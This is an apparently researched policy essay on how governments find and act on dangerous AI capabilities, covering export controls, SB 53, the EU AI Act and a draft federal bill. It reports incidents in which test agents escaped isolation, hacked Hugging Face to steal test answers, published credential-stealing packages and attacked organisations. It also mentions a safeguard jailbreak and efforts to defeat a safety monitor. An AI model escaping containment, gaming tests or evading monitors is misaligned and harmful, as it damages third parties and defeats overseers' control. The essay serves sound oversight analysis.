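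By the end of the month Anthropic had tested this comparison more thoroughly. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic listed, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model, could produce the same demonstration.

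If that is right, Amazon's finding was poor evidence of the danger that officials described, because a result that Haiku 4.5 can match shows almost nothing about whether Fable 5 was giving the public Mythos-level help. The finding did prove that the safeguards had a gap. The output that got through was harmless, but something worse might also have got through. Checking that would have required more tests of the same technique on harder targets.

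Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake. One outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, agreed with it. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", though she had received the report from Anthropic.

The administration responded to the comparison by saying that Fable 5 was a different kind of model. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This can be true even if Anthropic's tests were perfect, because Anthropic compared what users could get through the gap in Fable 5's safeguards with what other models offer, while the official compared the full capabilities of the model behind those safeguards. GPT-5.5 could match everything in Amazon's report and still be much less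 capable at hacking than Mythos 5. Which comparison matters depends on whether safeguards count and how likely it was that someone would get past the remaining ones.

Another possible reason for the order is that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass, and that it already blocked its products inside China. Such access would fit the regulation in Lutnick's letter far better than Amazon's finding does, because the regulation concerns what foreign services can obtain. If this was the real reason, the public argument about Fable 5's safeguards was largely irrelevant to the order.

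Kessler told the House hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which is in a different part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. CAISI could hold that view and still consider the remaining risk too high, but one would hardly expect such a finding to lead to an emergency order.

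### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed as they were. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government had approved its users.

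Lutnick withdrew the whole control on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to DW, Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

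One customer, an American legal software company called Legion that employs Canadian developers, sued on 23 June, saying that it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", as quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model counted as informational material, like a book or a film, which section 4817 bars Commerce from controlling, by incorporating an exemption from sanctions law.

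Legion had good reason to challenge the government's legal authority rather than the facts behind the order, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, including the rule against arbitrary and capricious findings. But no judge considered that challenge. Legion dropped the case within days of the order's end, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

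### The definition behind the order

The order's text defined its scope exactly by naming two products, so nobody had to measure anything to know that it covered Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5. But other developers can't tell from the names alone why those models were covered or whether their own next model will be.

Officials seem to have judged models by comparing them with Mythos. The official who spoke to Axios said that anything at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. Commerce published no tests for "Mythos level", and the phrase doesn't specify whether to judge a model with or without its safeguards. Officials acted as if safeguards counted, since they intervened when one failed and relented after Anthropic added another. They also acted as if the user's identity counted, since they let approved organisations have Mythos 5 first.

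A capability prohibition with a hearing would have forced Commerce to be more specific. The department would have had to show what Fable 5 did once someone got past the filter, how often it did so, and how much more this helped an attacker than a free rival model would. Under section 744.22, it might also have had to show how a foreign military-intelligence service was likely to get access, and how large a risk is "unacceptable". When Anthropic offered the new filter, somebody would have had to explain why the remaining risk was small enough. Commerce may have had good answers, but Anthropic obeyed the letter within five hours and nobody made the department give them.

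Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started drafting a scale for the severity of a jailbreak. It would score how much the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on what it adds to existing tools. Officials could use such a scale only after deciding what score justifies an order, and they might not want to leave that decision to companies that sell the models.

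Without a published standard, outsiders also could not tell whether Commerce had treated Anthropic like any other company. In February the government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export order. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the earlier measures were punishment for criticising the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, however, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons in a related case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). If Commerce had published test results for Fable 5 and its rivals, measured against the same limit, outsiders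 could have checked whether the export order was connected to the dispute.

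## Who makes the finding, when, and with what access

Commerce Department officials decided in private that two Claude models were too dangerous to export, and they never had to show a court their evidence. A law on dangerous capabilities could give this decision to someone else. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from finding a danger. A regulator is more independent but has to ask the developer for most of the evidence. Legislators can also bring in outside evaluators or require officials to convince a judge.

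### Frameworks that developers write themselves

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state doesn't set a level of capability that counts as too dangerous. The attorney general can sue a company that doesn't keep to the thresholds and safeguards it chose. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

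This spares legislators from having to define a dangerous capability, but companies with vague frameworks have less to violate. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

The first public dispute about such a framework concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. In its report, OpenAI treated the model as High only as a precaution, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that this was "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

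The framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that a High rating required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

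In its defence, OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said, based on indirect tests and the opinions of its own experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

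OpenAI's report on the model contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. It saw no evidence that the model had the autonomy or the inclination to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. But it also said the model's practice attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company only after the fact, and it conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal case that internal use was safe.

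OpenAI effectively used two burdens of proof. It treated the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because nobody had shown otherwise. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would probably have had to add the safeguards, even on its own reading of the framework.

A judge could reasonably decide the case either way. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. But a framework isn't a contract, and judges are reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it lacked warning, though, because it wrote the rule. SB 53 excuses false or misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

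No judge has had to decide the matter. In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. By early December it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, in what it believed was an isolated environment. Agents running on these models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions. According to a letter from 15 state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

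The attack happened only five months after OpenAI had relied on GPT-5.3-Codex's lack of long-range autonomy to explain why the safeguards hadn't been needed. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, because that was an older model. But a framework that depends on such a finding needs frequent retesting.

Critics also asked whether the new models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models plainly qualified but conceded that OpenAI might dispute whether the flaws were severe enough, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue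 models may mean the company has*. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about it. A successful attack on a real company therefore didn't settle whether the models met OpenAI's own threshold.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and sued on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state also says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

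According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

Neither claim requires the state to prove that a model reached a particular capability level. The state must still show that OpenAI's conduct was, for instance, misleading or unreasonably dangerous, and OpenAI's earlier warnings about its models' hacking skills could help with that. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous. A company that candidly rates a model High therefore gives the state evidence for a different case.

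The suit also shows that subpoena power doesn't guarantee useful answers. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, the investigators still know little more than the public does.

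### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance.

If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code would reveal little about what Model M has learned, so the testers would want a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and perhaps the weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover both.

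Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if its tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard falls between a general worry about large models and proof that the model is dangerous. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer and make binding any promises the developer offers.

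Article 101 backs this up with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, refuses access to a model, or gives incomplete or misleading answers. Developers can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it decides, and the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

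Companies can be fined for misleading answers, which should make their formal replies more reliable than blog posts. The Commission has sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, and some of the requests are about copyright, according to the Swiss news agency AWP. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude got onto the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

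In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Timing may limit the fines. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them under Article 101 has applied only since 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The companies would surely argue that the Commission can't fine them for what they did in July. The Commission would have a safer case if the same failings continued after 2 August, or if a company gave it misleading answers in the autumn.

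### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

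The text partly supports the official, because the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". However, the Act defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That seems to describe a planned trial, and OpenAI didn't plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

The official's reading also means that the Act didn't yet apply when the mistakes that let the agents out, such as the flawed isolation and poor monitoring, happened. A company with equally poor isolation whose agents happened to stay inside would have broken no rule. The Act would then work like an outcome prohibition, even though its duties to assess and reduce risks are supposed to prevent such outcomes.

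A better argument for the Commission is that OpenAI was preparing to release one of the two models. It released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites the view that a developer planning to put a model on the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch. On this view, the Commission could now examine how OpenAI assessed Sol in the spring. People familiar with the planned proceedings gave Bloomberg a similar theory, that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

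It is harder to apply the Act to the unreleased model, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI said it never intended to release. The Act's preamble supports the Commission by suggesting that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a preamble can't override Article 2(8), so the Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

The law is also unclear about which incidents a developer must report. The duty covers "serious incidents", but legislators defined that term for finished AI systems and never adapted the definition to models. The closest category for the Hugging Face attack is serious harm to property, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding.

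OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office. LawAI notes that OpenAI didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

### Outside evaluators and a judge

Anthropic's draft federal bill would involve more people in the finding. The company shared it with members of Congress, who are considering several competing proposals. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, large developers would test their own models, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review both the developers and the models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

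Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and show that the model could foreseeably soon cause a disaster on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risks (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion). Only disasters involving biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape their developers' control would count. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

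| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for the danger | The developer | The developer, then the Commission | The developer and registered evaluators |
| What they compare the model with | The developer's own thresholds | The Act's duties and its concept of systemic risk | A near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Who can act | The attorney general, by suing for a penalty | The Commission, by ordering measures or a fine | Commerce, by asking a judge to halt the model |
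| When a court gets involved | Before any penalty | After the decision, if the developer appeals | Before any halt |

Anthropic has an interest in making Commerce go to court, because the department's export order cut customers off from two of the company's models within hours. Under the draft bill, a judge would have asked how Amazon's finding about Fable 5 showed a near-term risk of a billion-dollar loss. If Claude Haiku 4.5 could do the same things, the department would have struggled to answer.

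American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and an order made without hearing the other side normally lasts at most 14 days. If the final bill allowed it, a judge could therefore pause a release on limited evidence while someone ran better tests.

The bill's threshold is a bigger obstacle because it concerns risk as well as capability. Suppose Commerce proves that Model M can break into 63 of 100 practice hospital networks. The judge still has to predict whether somebody will soon use it in an attack costing more than $1 billion. Baker Botts points out that none of the disclosed incidents caused losses or deaths on the bill's scale. A company's lawyers would raise this at any hearing, although the next incident could still reach that scale.

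Evaluators could give the judge some independent evidence, but their independence is at risk if developers choose and pay them. An evaluator who often raises the alarm may then lose business to one who rarely does. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. Legislators could reduce the risk by having Commerce assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers.

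Four nonprofits have asked a court to act without any such procedure. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now makes Grok. The complaint relies heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about AI, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Such statements may show that the companies foresaw a danger, but most are about future AI and don't establish what any present model can do. Private plaintiffs under this California law must also show that they lost money or property, which may stop the case before a judge considers any evidence about the models.

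### The reward for not looking

Any rule that depends on what a developer finds gives the developer a reason not to look. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of whatever assessments they choose to make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. LawAI points out that a developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

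Suppose, with invented figures, that a test of Model M costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a capability that would delay its release, at a cost of $50 million. Testing then has an expected cost of

$1 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $11 million.

If untested models can go on sale freely, the developer saves $11 million by not testing, so a $1 million fine wouldn't be enough to make it test. But if the law treats every untested model as having the capability, skipping the test costs the full $50 million, so the developer will test.

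The sums leave out the company's reputation, its liability if something goes wrong, and the decency of its staff, all of which favour testing. They still suggest that a default rule can do more to encourage testing than a modest fine. Applying the rule to every student project would be unreasonable, so legislators would have to limit it to large developers or models above a compute threshold.

Incident reporting has the same weakness. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require physical harm. A foreign government could steal a model's weights, and the developer would not have to report it unless the theft led to injury or death. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer can easily persuade itself that this hasn't happened.

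LawAI recommends that developers report events that others could verify, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or attacking a computer system on its own, even if nobody is hurt. It would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by failing to watch. The July attack shows the need for these procedures, since OpenAI missed it for days. LawAI would extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general models, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model that led the attack exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations.

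### Secrets and dangerous tests

A regulator needs to see things that developers want to keep secret. When California required companies to publish information about their training data, xAI sued, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The objection has some basis, since training datasets have commercial value partly because competitors can't see them.

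But xAI objected to publication, and a regulator can usually do its work without publishing anything. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from their public documents if they explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years. The AI Act requires officials to keep confidential what they receive. A developer therefore has a much weaker reason to withhold test logs from a regulator than from the public.

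Some tests are themselves dangerous, because a thorough test requires the most dangerous version of the model. The attack on Hugging Face began as an evaluation of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. Switching them off is good practice for measuring capability, because a test with the filters on may show only how well the filters work. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to report results for a "fully elicited" model.

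The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. A pause was reasonable after what had happened. A permanent ban would be a mistake, because nobody could then learn before a release whether a model like Model M can break into a hospital's computer systems.

Legislators could instead regulate how testers contain a model. They might require computers with no physical connection to the internet, a way to stop every agent at once, and monitoring by people who don't rely on the tested model's own reports. These rules should also cover government laboratories and outside evaluators, because their isolation can fail too. Britain's planned exception for testing image generators would protect authorised testers from prosecution, but a model that escapes during testing could also harm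 people who have no part in the test.

Existing criminal law may not cover such an escape. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a plausible argument under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, but would face hard questions about intent, since nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. It wants Congress to extend the law to developers and deployers who recklessly let agents break into other people's systems. Recklessness is a sensible standard because it would punish companies that ignored warnings without deterring careful testing.

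### When the model changes after the test

Test results apply to the version tested, and companies often change a model right up to its release. Irregular and Apollo Research both tested a "near-final" version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Specialists spent more than 3,500 hours trying to defeat its safety monitor, but they used earlier models, and OpenAI changed the monitor's settings several times during that work. OpenAI thought the differences were unlikely to matter much. That may be right, but a regulator would have to rely on OpenAI's judgment.

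An evaluator can check whether a released model has the same weights as the tested one by comparing their cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file containing the weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so if the released model's fingerprint matches the one in the test report, the weights are the same. A different fingerprint doesn't show whether the change was trivial or made the model much better at hacking, so someone has to decide which changes require a new test. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the scaffold or the filters, which the developer would have to record separately.

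Regulators also have to decide how early to assess a model. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 requires developers to publish a report each time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. But the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a regulator that waited for a release would never have assessed it. Regulators should make a first finding before a company lets a model run with tools on its own network, and another before customers get access to the model.

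When a model stays on its developer's servers, the regulator may struggle to get access but can order the developer to switch it off. If the weights are openly released, the regulator can test the model without asking permission, but a recall order under Article 93 would only stop the developer from offering further copies.

A developer could reduce this problem by first offering the model only through its own servers for a few months, while outsiders tested a version without safeguards. If the testers found nothing serious, the developer could then publish the weights. Competitors and universities would have to wait longer for them, and the tests could miss something, but a regulator that found a danger during those months could still act on it.
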